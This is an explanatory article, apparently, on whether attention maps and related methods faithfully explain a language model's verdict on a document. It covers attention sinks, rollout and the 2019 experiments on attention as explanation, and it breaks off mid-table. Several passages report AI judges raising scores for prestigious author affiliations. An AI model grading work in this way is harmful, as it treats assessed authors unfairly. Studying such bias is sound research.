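# Attention maps and relevance propagation as explanations of a language model's judgement of a document

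## What it means to explain a model's verdict on a document

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next piece. People now use these models to judge documents as well as to write them. In an appraisal, a model reads a document and returns a verdict on it, such as a grade, a rating, a ranking or a predicted court ruling. An explanation of the verdict is an account of how the model arrived at it for that one document. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, call this a local explanation, while a global explanation covers how the model works overall. A common form of local explanation is the highlight, a passage that some method marks as important to the verdict.

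The Singapore Education Ministry's tool Markly helps teachers mark geography essays, with English, history and social studies planned next (Tushara, 2026, *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*). South Korea's National Education Commission is considering using AI to grade essay answers in the college entrance exam (Jung, 2026, *Korea considers using AI to grade CSAT essay answers*). *ROBoto2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) presents a web platform on which a language model reads a clinical trial report and answers the standard questions about the trial's risk of bias, giving supporting passages. A human reviewer can then correct the answers. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini rate 96,800 journal articles on the four-star scale of the UK's national research assessment.

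Language models are sometimes used to review documents without giving a verdict. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, attached one AI review to each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that these reviews contained no scores or recommendations. An author can respond to each point in a written review, whereas a bare score of "3" gives no reasons to respond to.

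The verdicts also differ from those of experts. 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes a Cambridge-led study in which three models that were current in spring 2026 graded 761 undergraduate essays. Their accuracy ranged from 35 to 65 per cent. They gave strong and weak essays marks that were too close to the middle, and they favoured longer essays with a wider vocabulary. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) covers research that found AI marks were generally higher than those of human markers. When a model in the Cambridge-led study graded the same essay again, however, it gave almost the same mark. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, would call that reliability, which they distinguish from validity, or whether the result measures what it should. Consistent marks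 don't show what the model responds to in an essay, which highlights are supposed to help identify.

### From text to a rating

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each token's position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of that token alone. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at each position. In each layer, attention heads add information from the same position and earlier ones, and then a feed-forward block adds the result of a calculation on the numbers at that position alone.

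*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attention head works in two steps. The head first compares the state at the current position with the states at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into attention weights that sum to one. It then takes a value vector, which is the content it copies, from each of those positions, multiplies each vector by its weight, and adds the results to the current state. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three positions, the head adds 0.7v₁ + 0.2v₂ + 0.1v₃. Because the weight only scales the value vector, a position with a large weight can still contribute little if its vector is close to zero.

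Attention heads use only the current and earlier positions, so the state at each word depends on that word and the text before it. Only the last position before the model's answer can draw on the whole input. There the model converts the final state into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The output token that gives the score, for example "4", is called the rating token.

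One of the responses that Thelwall and Yang received read "Score: 3*". The fourth of its five tokens, "3", was the rating. ChatGPT's interface also returned the most likely alternatives at that position. The probability of "3" was 0.9968, that of "2" was 0.0032 and that of "4" was 0.00005. The expected rating is the average of the three ratings, weighted by their probabilities after rescaling them to sum to one. Here it is 2.997. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses the same formula when models score summaries.

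The expected rating keeps information that the printed score discards. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the expected rating agreed with human preferences more often than the single most likely score in 92 of 120 benchmark comparisons. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scoring from the distribution usually works better. However, commercial interfaces return only the most likely tokens, five in Thelwall and Yang's work and twenty in the interface that *Auditing the Judge* (2026) examines. The expected rating can also vary between runs. When Thelwall and Yang sent an identical query several times, it was 3.08 on some runs and 3.18 on others, so a single run on such an interface can't show that a passage shifted the rating by 0.1.

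### A study rated 3.2

Suppose that a model must rate the quality of a study from 1 to 5 after reading four sentences:

- A: "Patients were allocated at random by computer."
- B: "A random number list decided each patient's group."
- C: "Forty per cent of patients left before the end."
- D: "The authors work at a leading university."

The model assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.05 to the ratings 1 to 5. The expected rating is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.2.

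A and B describe the same merit in different words, random allocation, which stops anyone from steering the healthier patients into one group. C describes a fault, because patients who leave may differ from those who stay. D is about the authors rather than the study.

An explanation of this verdict must specify whether it explains the printed rating, the expected rating or the rating logits, because one can change without another. The printed rating is 3, the most likely one. An edit that moved 0.10 of probability from "4" to "3" would lower the expected rating from 3.2 to 3.1 but leave the printed rating at 3. A passage that added the same amount to all five rating logits would contribute to each logit but leave the relative probabilities of the ratings unchanged.

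The choice between explaining a model's likeliest rating and its expected rating can decide whether an influence shows up at all. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the same 252 conference submissions with different author affiliations. For accepted papers, Ministral 8B's likeliest rating was higher for the stronger university in 4.3 per cent of pairings, higher for the weaker one in 1.5 per cent, and otherwise tied, so someone who looked only at printed scores would have found little to explain. The expected rating was higher for the stronger university in 68.6 per cent of pairings and for the weaker one in 26.6 per cent. These percentages include differences as small as 0.01 and don't show how large the differences were.

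### Reading, contribution and alteration

A highlighted sentence can mean that the model attended to it, that it contributed part of the score, or that the score would have been different without it. Some of these can be true when others are false, but people tend to assume all three.

Each set of attention weights shows only where one head read from at one position, and each layer has many heads. The states a head reads are already mixtures of content from different positions. By the middle layers, the state at the last word of B may include content that other heads moved there from A, so a head that reads from B can pick up content from A. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive large weights but contribute little.

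Contribution concerns how the model computed the score from the text as it stands. Ferrando and colleagues show that the final logits are the sum of terms from the starting state and from each head and feed-forward block. This division among components is exact if one holds the model's normalisation factors fixed. There is no equally natural way to divide the logits among the document's sentences, because a single component's output may depend on several sentences together. Any method that colours sentences by contribution therefore needs a rule for splitting their joint effect, and the colours depend on the rule chosen.

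Finding out what would change the score requires running the model again on altered versions of the document. If A and B both report random allocation, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the rating may barely change. If both are removed, the document no longer reports the study's main merit. Ferrando and colleagues describe the usual inference from removing a token, which is that the token had no influence if the probability of the output stays the same. That inference can fail here because the model may have used both A and B while needing only one.

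The effect of altering a sentence also depends on how it is altered. Changing "Forty" to "Four" in C turns a serious fault into a minor one. Deleting C leaves no information about dropouts, which an assessor may treat as a separate problem; the standard questions on risk of bias include "no information" as a possible answer. Some influences can't be highlighted because they don't belong to any one part of the text, such as an essay's length when longer essays earn better marks, as in the Cambridge-led study.

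### Whether the reason was a good one

Suppose all the evidence agrees that sentence A mattered. Attention heads read from it, it raised the score, and the rating drops when A and B are both removed. The model may have connected random allocation with a fair comparison between groups. Or it may have responded to the word "random", and would have done the same for "We interviewed a random sample of the nurses". The highlight looks the same in either case, because it marks a place in the text and doesn't show how the model got from that text to its verdict.

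Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, measured how often models reach a correct verdict with the wrong evidence, or a wrong verdict with the right evidence. They had ten models judge 1,048 items on risk of bias from 659 clinical trials, and compared the models' evidence with the sentences that human assessors had quoted. Depending on the model, 32 to 48 per cent of all items combined a correct verdict with evidence that did not match. That figure may overstate how often the models guessed, because a match required an overlap of at least 0.8 (shared text divided by the combined text), and a model that used the right sentence but quoted it loosely would fail. The reverse error matters more for highlights, because even when the evidence matched, the models reached the wrong verdict in 19 to 40 per cent of cases.

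*A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that, with older models, ChatGPT's quality scores were best when it received only an article's title and abstract, and worse when it received the full text. The paper takes this as a sign that the model guesses from summary information rather than evaluating the research. A map that accurately highlighted the abstract would look reasonable even if the model were guessing in this way.

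Sentence D raises the same problem more uncomfortably. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, gave GPT-4o-mini identical manuscripts under randomly chosen author names and universities. A less prestigious university lowered the quality score by about 1.0 per cent when the model acted as editor and 0.6 per cent when it acted as reviewer. The effect is small, and the study used ten published papers and one model that is now old, but the random assignment leaves little doubt about the cause.

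A model that raises its rating because of D has departed from the Cochrane procedure for clinical trials, even if leading universities do run better trials. As Huang and colleagues describe the procedure, assessors answer factual questions about a trial's methods, fixed rules turn the answers into risk levels, and the worst level generally decides the overall judgement. Assessors do not consider the standing of the authors' university. This is a firmer objection to using affiliation than the one Howell and colleagues give, which is that their manuscripts were identical, so the affiliation could not carry information about the work. Their objection holds for their experiment, where chance assigned the universities, but less obviously for real papers. Real papers do not show how carefully a laboratory kept its records, and affiliation may carry information about this because a well-equipped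 laboratory may do more careful work on average.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output.

Suppose D did raise the study's rating. One method highlights only A, B and C. A specialist in clinical trials would be pleased with this explanation, which weighs randomisation against dropouts. It is plausible, but it leaves out the one influence that ought to worry anybody. Another method highlights D as well. This explanation makes the verdict look worse but is more faithful, and the people who run the system can act on it by removing author details before the model sees the next study. If they had chosen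 the method whose highlights looked more sensible, they would have chosen the first. Models sometimes state a reason like D in writing. Macharla Vasu and colleagues quote a review that includes the line "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign", though whether written reasons are themselves faithful is a separate question.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. They also conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human opinion, because a person who could tell at a glance whether an explanation was accurate would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations help people make better decisions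 is not enough to establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model without learning anything about how it works.

This confusion persists in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026), which compares three highlighting methods and defines faithfulness by whether the marked words "plausibly influence the model's prediction". The confusion may do little harm on film reviews, where "wonderful" probably does drive the output, but it would do a great deal of harm with sentence D.

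In *Fine Grained Evaluation of LLMs-as-Judges*, Saha and Mitra (2026) examined whether models that judge a document's relevance are right for the right reasons. They asked the models to copy out the relevant passages and compared these with passages that people had marked. On one collection, the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, marked more than half of the document in about 81 per cent of cases, which is useful evidence of how precisely it can locate relevant text. Agreement with human markings is evidence that a model's explanation is plausible, but the model could still copy out the expected passages after basing its verdict on others.

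Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful at all. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They treat highlights as claims that researchers can test, for instance by deleting the marked text. Such claims rest on the assumption that the parts of a document contribute independently of one another, but A and B clearly may not. A method could therefore be accurate enough on a version of the study that mentions random allocation once but misleading on the version that mentions it twice.

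## What an attention map shows

An attention map displays the attention weights of one head at every position in the text. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, call this the easiest and most popular way to interpret a model's decisions. The model already computes these weights to produce its rating, so they are part of that calculation rather than an estimate made afterwards. However, a large weight on a sentence implies much less about the rating than it appears to.

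### One head, step by step

An attention head starts from the states in the residual stream. It multiplies each state by three matrices that the model learned in training, which gives a query, a key and a value vector for every position. The head then compares the query at the current position with the key at each position it can read from. It does this with a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. A query of (2, 1) and a key of (3, −1) give 6 − 1 = 5. For lists of a given length, the dot product is largest when they point in the same direction. The score for position j is

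sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

where q is the query, kⱼ is the key at position j, and d is the number of entries in each. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing merely because the lists have many entries. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Here exp(s) means *e* to the power s, and n is the current position. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

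output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Another matrix converts this output to the size of the residual stream, where the model adds it to the current state. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that converting the value vectors individually before adding them up gives the same result. The head's contribution is then a sum with one term for each position. From here on, "value vector" means the converted vector.

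Attention weights come from a softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores. If the opening token has a weight of 0.70 and sentence A has 0.10, the opening token's score is higher by ln 7, or about 1.95. Adding 10 to every score would leave both weights unchanged. A large weight therefore shows that a position matched the query better than the others did, but not that it matched well.

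### What a heatmap tool displays

A heatmap tool draws the weights of one head as a grid. Each row stands for a position where the head reads, each column for a position it reads from, and a darker cell means a larger weight. Half the grid is empty because no position can read from later ones.

The relevant row for a verdict is the one for the last position before the rating token, where the model computes the probabilities of the ratings. The rating token's own row is the wrong one because the model computes it after choosing the rating, to produce the next token.

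Each head has its own map. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so one verdict comes with 1,024 maps. The largest model in the same family has 16,128 heads (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). In *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models*, Seo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) drew one map for a Wikipedia article of 2,233 tokens, which gives a grid of almost five million cells. Only one row of each map matters for a rating, but for an article of that length, that row from all 1,024 maps would still contain about 2.3 million weights in total.

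A single attention map of a verdict therefore comes from a chosen head or layer, or from combining many maps. Averaging can hide a head that does something specific. Choosing freely among 1,024 maps makes it easy to find one that highlights the expected sentence. Outsiders can't make these maps for a model such as ChatGPT because its interface doesn't return attention weights.

### From weights to contributions

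This example uses the study that received an expected rating of 3.2 and one attention head at the last position before the rating. To keep the arithmetic short, each sentence counts as a single unit with one weight and one value vector. In a real prompt, every token has its own weight, and the instructions to the model also receive some weight.

| Text | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
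|---|---|---|---|
| Opening token | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| A: random allocation by computer | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B: random number list | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| C: forty per cent left | 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 |
| D: leading university | 0.08 | 2 | 0.16 |

On the attention map, the opening token would be by far the darkest and C the faintest. Multiplying each token's weight by the length of that token's value vector moves the opening token to last place and C to joint first with D.

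This correction comes from Kobayashi and colleagues, who call it norm-based analysis (a vector's norm is its length). They tested it on BERT, an older Google model that reads text in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on punctuation and on the special markers that separate passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contributed little, because their vectors were short where their weights were large. For the separator marker, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69.

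The correction matters less for ordinary words. In BERT, the length of a vector was typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average for its head, so the fourfold difference between A and C in the example is unusually large. Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length. On a clinical trial report, the corrected map would therefore tend to favour technical terms over common words, regardless of how much they affected the rating.

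Neither the weight nor the product shows whether C raised or lowered the rating. Depending on its direction, a vector of length 4 could make "2" more likely or "4" more likely, or it could carry information about grammar that affects neither. If the contributions of C and D pointed in exactly opposite directions, they would cancel, even though each scores 0.16. A reader who sees C highlighted will probably assume that the model marked the study down for its dropouts, but that comes from the reader's own knowledge of clinical trials.

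The weights can also be arbitrary in a way the map doesn't show. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a text has more positions than a value vector has entries before conversion (64 in BERT), many different sets of weights can give exactly the same output. For example, if sentences A and B had identical value vectors, weights of 0.10 and 0.08 would have the same effect as weights of 0.18 and 0. B would look nearly as important as A in the first map and irrelevant in the second, but the rating would be the same. The model does compute one particular set of weights, so the map accurately records how much the head drew from each position, but nothing later in the network depends on how the 0.18 was split.

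### Attention sinks

The weight of 0.70 on the opening token is realistic. In most language models the first position is an attention sink, and it usually holds a marker that only signals the start of the text. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a standard model the first token received 46.7 per cent of attention on average across layers, and 83 per cent in one layer. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports 56 per cent in layers 4 to 11, where sinks are strongest.

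Other studies count heads instead of averaging weights. Barbero and colleagues report that 46 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the opening token an average weight above 0.8, as do 78 per cent of those in the largest version. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a lower threshold of 0.3 and found a sink in 99 per cent of the heads of Llama 3 8B, and in 91 per cent when they replaced the text with random tokens. The most conspicuous feature of an attention map therefore appears even when the text is meaningless. In the same model, the opening token's value vectors were much shorter than the average for other tokens, as in the example.

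Sinks also occur further into the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes secondary sinks, which form in the middle layers. They arise on uninformative tokens at any point in a text, last for between 2 and 22 layers, and draw less attention than the opening token. In a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, the tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 behaved normally up to layer 22 and then became sinks. The researchers found secondary sinks in several generations of Qwen models but not in Llama 3.1 or Phi-4. Their texts were long solutions to mathematics problems, so it is still unclear how often secondary sinks arise in essays or trial reports.

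### Why sinks form

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of the phenomenon. One of the most influential explanations it describes starts from the softmax formula, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no token is relevant. The head then changes the current state least if it places those weights on a token with a very short value vector, because this adds almost nothing to the state. Barbero and colleagues show a clear case in the model Gemma 7B, where one head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker, which has the shortest value vector of all the tokens in their example.

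Two experiments support this explanation. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to one billion parameters with a function whose weights need not sum to one, and no sinks formed. Qiu and colleagues kept softmax but added a gate that can shrink a head's output towards zero, which cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. However, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that the gate did not have this effect in models of about one million parameters. It also reports that changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink. Models this small are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger, but the result suggests that requiring the weights to sum to one is not enough on its own to produce a sink.

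Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks are useful because they limit mixing between positions. Every layer mixes content between positions, and with many layers and a long text the states could become so similar that the model loses the differences between words. A head that reads from a sink mixes very little. To test this, they changed one word in a text, for instance "greatest" to "best", and traced the effect through Gemma 7B. The change altered the states at other positions much more when they had removed the opening marker. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths, and those trained on pieces of only 128 tokens formed almost no sinks. This proposal is compatible with the softmax explanation, because softmax forces a head to put its weight somewhere, and putting it on a sink would help the model keep words distinct.

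Neither account explains why the first position becomes the sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points to the rule that heads read only backwards. The first token can read only itself, but every later position can read it, which makes it the same stable target for all of them. Ran-Milo and colleagues confirmed the role of position in GPT-2. The first token's share of attention fell from 56 to 1.7 per cent when they gave it the second token's position code, but hardly changed when they erased its content and kept its position code.

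*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how the sink arises in many current models. Early feed-forward blocks write extremely large numbers into a few entries of the state at certain tokens. The normalisation step before the next attention heads then turns these states into nearly the same vector, so the tokens' keys are almost identical in every prompt. A head whose queries match that key will read from the sink whatever the document contains. The details vary between models. Ran-Milo and colleagues note that GPT-2's sink depends on components missing from other models that also have sinks.

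### What filtering out sinks fixes

The usual remedy is to delete the opening token's column from the map and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. In the example, A then has 0.33, B and D have 0.27 each, and C has 0.13. Differences between sentences that were too faint to see become visible, but the ranking doesn't change, and C is still last. The rescaled map still leaves out the lengths of the value vectors and the direction of their effect.

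Rescaling can also hide how little attention a head gives the text. Suppose another head gives the opening token 0.97 of its attention and the four sentences 0.010, 0.008, 0.004 and 0.008. After filtering, its map is identical to the first head's, although it gave the study only a tenth as much attention. A tool that filters sinks should therefore display the share of attention it removed.

Deleting only the first column leaves any secondary sinks in place, so a meaningless token in the middle of a report could still be the darkest spot on the map in some layers. Wong and colleagues found secondary sinks by checking whether a token's state pointed in nearly the same direction as the opening token's. A heatmap tool could apply the same check at each layer.

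Sinks may also not be empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis arguing that the sink carries structured information about the whole input and shapes what the model writes. If so, a filtered map omits something that affects the rating, though it does not belong to any one sentence. Hiding the token in a picture is different from deleting it from the input. Barbero and colleagues trained small models in which a marker always came first, and later leaving it out raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

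Newer designs may make filtering less necessary, but some also have fewer layers that an attention map can cover. Kimi K3, a model with a context window of one million tokens, uses the gate against sinks. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of its 93 layers replace softmax attention with a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads. These layers have no softmax weights for individual earlier positions, so an ordinary attention map can cover only the other 24.

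### Mixed content and attention rollout

Filtering and norm-based weighting both assume that the state at a sentence's position represents that sentence. This is roughly true in the first layer but becomes less true with each later layer, as content from different positions mixes. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much mixing occurs in BERT by measuring how sensitive each state was to each input word. After the first layer, the word at a position accounted for a median of 30.6 per cent of the total sensitivity. The median fell to 14.4 per cent at layer 6 and 10.7 per cent at layer 12. The word at the position was still usually the largest single contributor, but in the last two layers another word contributed more for about 30 per cent of tokens.

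In the example, the state at D can contain information from all four sentences. A head in a late layer that puts most of its weight on D may therefore be retrieving information about the random allocation or the dropouts. In that case, a highlight on D would wrongly suggest that the university made the model judge the document more favourably.

Abnar and Zuidema saw the effect on the maps themselves. They trained a model with six layers to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural after phrases such as "the key to the cabinets". In the first layers the weights differed clearly between words, but above the third layer they were almost uniform. To trace the content back to the input, they devised attention rollout. It first averages the maps of all the heads in a layer into one matrix W, in which each row contains the weights at one position. It then combines this with the identity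 matrix I, which represents the content that each position keeps from the layer below:

M = 0.5W + 0.5I

Multiplying the matrices M of all the layers gives each input position's share in each final state. This multiplies the shares along each route that content could have taken from the input position to the final state, then adds the products for all the routes.

Consider an example with two layers and two sentences, A and B. In the first layer, the position of B reads from A with a weight of 0.6 and from itself with 0.4, while the last position reads only from itself. After averaging with I, the state at B is 0.3 A and 0.7 B. In the second layer, the last position reads from A with 0.2 and from B with 0.8. Averaging halves these weights to 0.1 and 0.4, and the position keeps 0.5 of its own state. The share of A is then 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.22, and that of B is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The raw map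 of the second layer makes B look four times as important as A, whereas rollout makes them almost equal.

In the six-layer model, rollout matched the effect of blanking out words better than the final layer's raw weights did. But rollout uses only the weights, so a token with a near-zero value vector counts as much as any other token with the same weight. It also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which can transform or erase content. The equal split between old and new content is an assumption, and real heads may add much more or much less than half. All the shares are positive, so rollout, like the raw map, can't show whether C raised or lowered the rating.

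Sinks make rollout still less useful for current language models. Abnar and Zuidema tested models in which each token can attend to tokens on both sides, and they warned that if tokens could attend only backwards, the result would be biased towards the first tokens. Suppose that every position in each of 32 layers gives the opening token 46.7 per cent of its attention, the average that Qiu and colleagues measured. Each layer then moves 23.35 per cent of the remaining share to the opening token, and none of it moves back. After 32 layers, 0.7665³², or about 0.02 per cent, is left for the rest of the input, including the document. Rescaling this remainder would give a readable picture, but the picture would depend on tiny quantities left over from a calculation that treated the sink as real content.

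Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each word to the final state. It has the same omissions. The computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a document twice as long takes sixteen times as much.

### Sentence-level maps for long documents

A person checking a grade or a rating usually wants to know which sentences mattered rather than which tokens. Seo and colleagues built SAVIS, a free tool that reduces the map to one value for each pair of sentences. That value is the largest attention weight between any token of one sentence and any token of the other, across all heads and layers. For the Wikipedia article of 2,233 tokens, this gave a 50 by 50 grid.

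They chose the maximum because an average would hide specialised heads. With 1,024 heads, a single weight of 0.9 adds less than 0.001 to the average, but it can determine the maximum by itself. Two sentences of 20 tokens each have 400 pairs of tokens, so the tool would take the largest of 409,600 weights and discard the rest. Long sentences have more chances of a high value than short ones. If the full stop after D were a secondary sink, D would be strongly linked to the rating while contributing almost nothing to it.

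Public relations specialists used SAVIS to examine how the model Gemma 7B rated comments on US environmental policy as 0 or 1 on qualities such as trust. One comment received a 0 for trust even though it opened with strong support for the policy. In the map, the link between that opening sentence and the rating had a value of only 0.06. The specialists then changed the prompt so that the model reasoned in writing before it answered, and average accuracy on 100 comments rose from 77.5 to 94 per cent.

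In one of the new outputs, the link between "The answer is 1." and the last sentence of the model's reasoning had a value of 1.0. Seo and colleagues conclude that this reasoning influenced the rating. They may well be right, but the value shows only that one head, at one token of "The answer is 1.", attended only to one token of the reasoning. The model may have computed the digit at a different position. The link also leads to the model's own words rather than to the comment, so one would have to trace the reasoning back to the comment to find out which part of it mattered.

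Seo and colleagues also compared several tools in a study of 20 participants, who looked for errors in the ratings and revised the prompts. On the policy comments, participants found an average of 7.2 errors with SAVIS, 5.3 with a tool that shows individual tokens, and 1.5 with no visualisation. Final accuracy was 88.5 per cent with SAVIS and 83.1 per cent without any tool. These results are good reasons to use SAVIS for improving prompts, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument they are not evidence of faithfulness. SAVIS also lays out the text sentence by sentence and lets users jump between the parts, which may help by itself. The researchers could have measured how much of the gain came from the attention weights by giving another group shuffled weights.

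## Experiments on whether attention explains a prediction

In 2019 several researchers tested attention weights by changing them inside a trained model and checking whether its output changed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, words with large weights should also be important by other measures, and moving the weight to different words should change the prediction. They tested both conditions on film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and several other datasets.

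The main models in these experiments were recurrent networks, which read a text and update their state after each word. These networks read in both directions, so the state at any word could carry content from the whole text. A single attention layer then gave each state a weight, and the model computed its prediction from the weighted sum of the states.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One ranked words by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input. The other ranked them by leave-one-out effect, which is how much the output changes when the word is removed. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

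On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out effects. Without ties, a τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings put 68.5 per cent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On messages about baseball and hockey, τ between attention and gradients averaged only 0.08 for one sport and 0.13 for the other.

Many words in a review are irrelevant, and their arbitrary order could lower τ even if attention identified the few words that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the gradient and leave-one-out rankings usually agreed with each other much more than either agreed with attention. Agreement with attention also improved when they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately. On film reviews, τ between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65.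 This suggests much of the disagreement came from mixing content between words before the attention layer.

To test the second expectation, they shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by at most 0.01. For one hostile film review, the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive, and its attention emphasised the word "waste". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same output. Shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of only 0.006.

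For discharge summaries that the model classified as showing diabetes, changing the attention weights often changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words were strong evidence of the disease. In most other cases, very different weights gave almost the same output.

This proves that the prediction did not depend on that particular set of weights, but the model may still have used "waste", because the state at "was" may already have contained content from "waste" when the attention layer read it. The two maps would then highlight different words even though the layer passed on much the same information in both cases, as with the identical value vectors of A and B in the earlier example.

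### Removing the most attended states

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a less demanding test. They left everything before the final attention layer unchanged, set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. This tested whether attention correctly ranks the states by their importance to the prediction, even if those states no longer represent individual words. In three of their four datasets, the models had to predict the ratings of reviews, a task close to appraising a document.

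Removing the state with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in a model that attends to whole sentences, more than 80 per cent of texts kept the same predicted class after either removal. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because documents repeat themselves. A question about sport may reveal its topic in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it, just as A and B both report random allocation.

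They then removed states one at a time, starting with the largest weight, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention often needed fewer than a random order, but ranking by gradients often needed even fewer. In ten of the 16 models that mixed content between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention in more than half of the texts. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

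Some models that attended to individual words kept their prediction until most of the words were removed. For these models, highlighting the top five words would leave out much of what was sufficient for the prediction. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance, which is a weaker claim than saying it explains nothing.

### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text without showing that any model would produce them. The search also had a great deal of freedom, because it could adjust the weight of every token, 179 in an average film review, to reproduce a single number.

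Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first was to train a model with equal attention weights. They compared models by F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the model finds, and has a maximum of 1. Equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news topics. They argue that collections where attention hardly helps can't be used to determine whether it explains predictions, and they dropped the two news collections. This is also a reason for caution when using attention maps, since a model that barely needs attention still produces a map.

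For the second test, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied widely between these models, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace could find different weights there. On single sentences from film reviews, the weights varied little.

In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. They fixed the weights for each text and trained the rest of the simpler model around them. In the fourth test, they trained a complete second model to match the original model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. This gave them another set of weights to use in the simpler model. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores with each set of weights.

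| Weights in the simple model | Film reviews | Single review sentences | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
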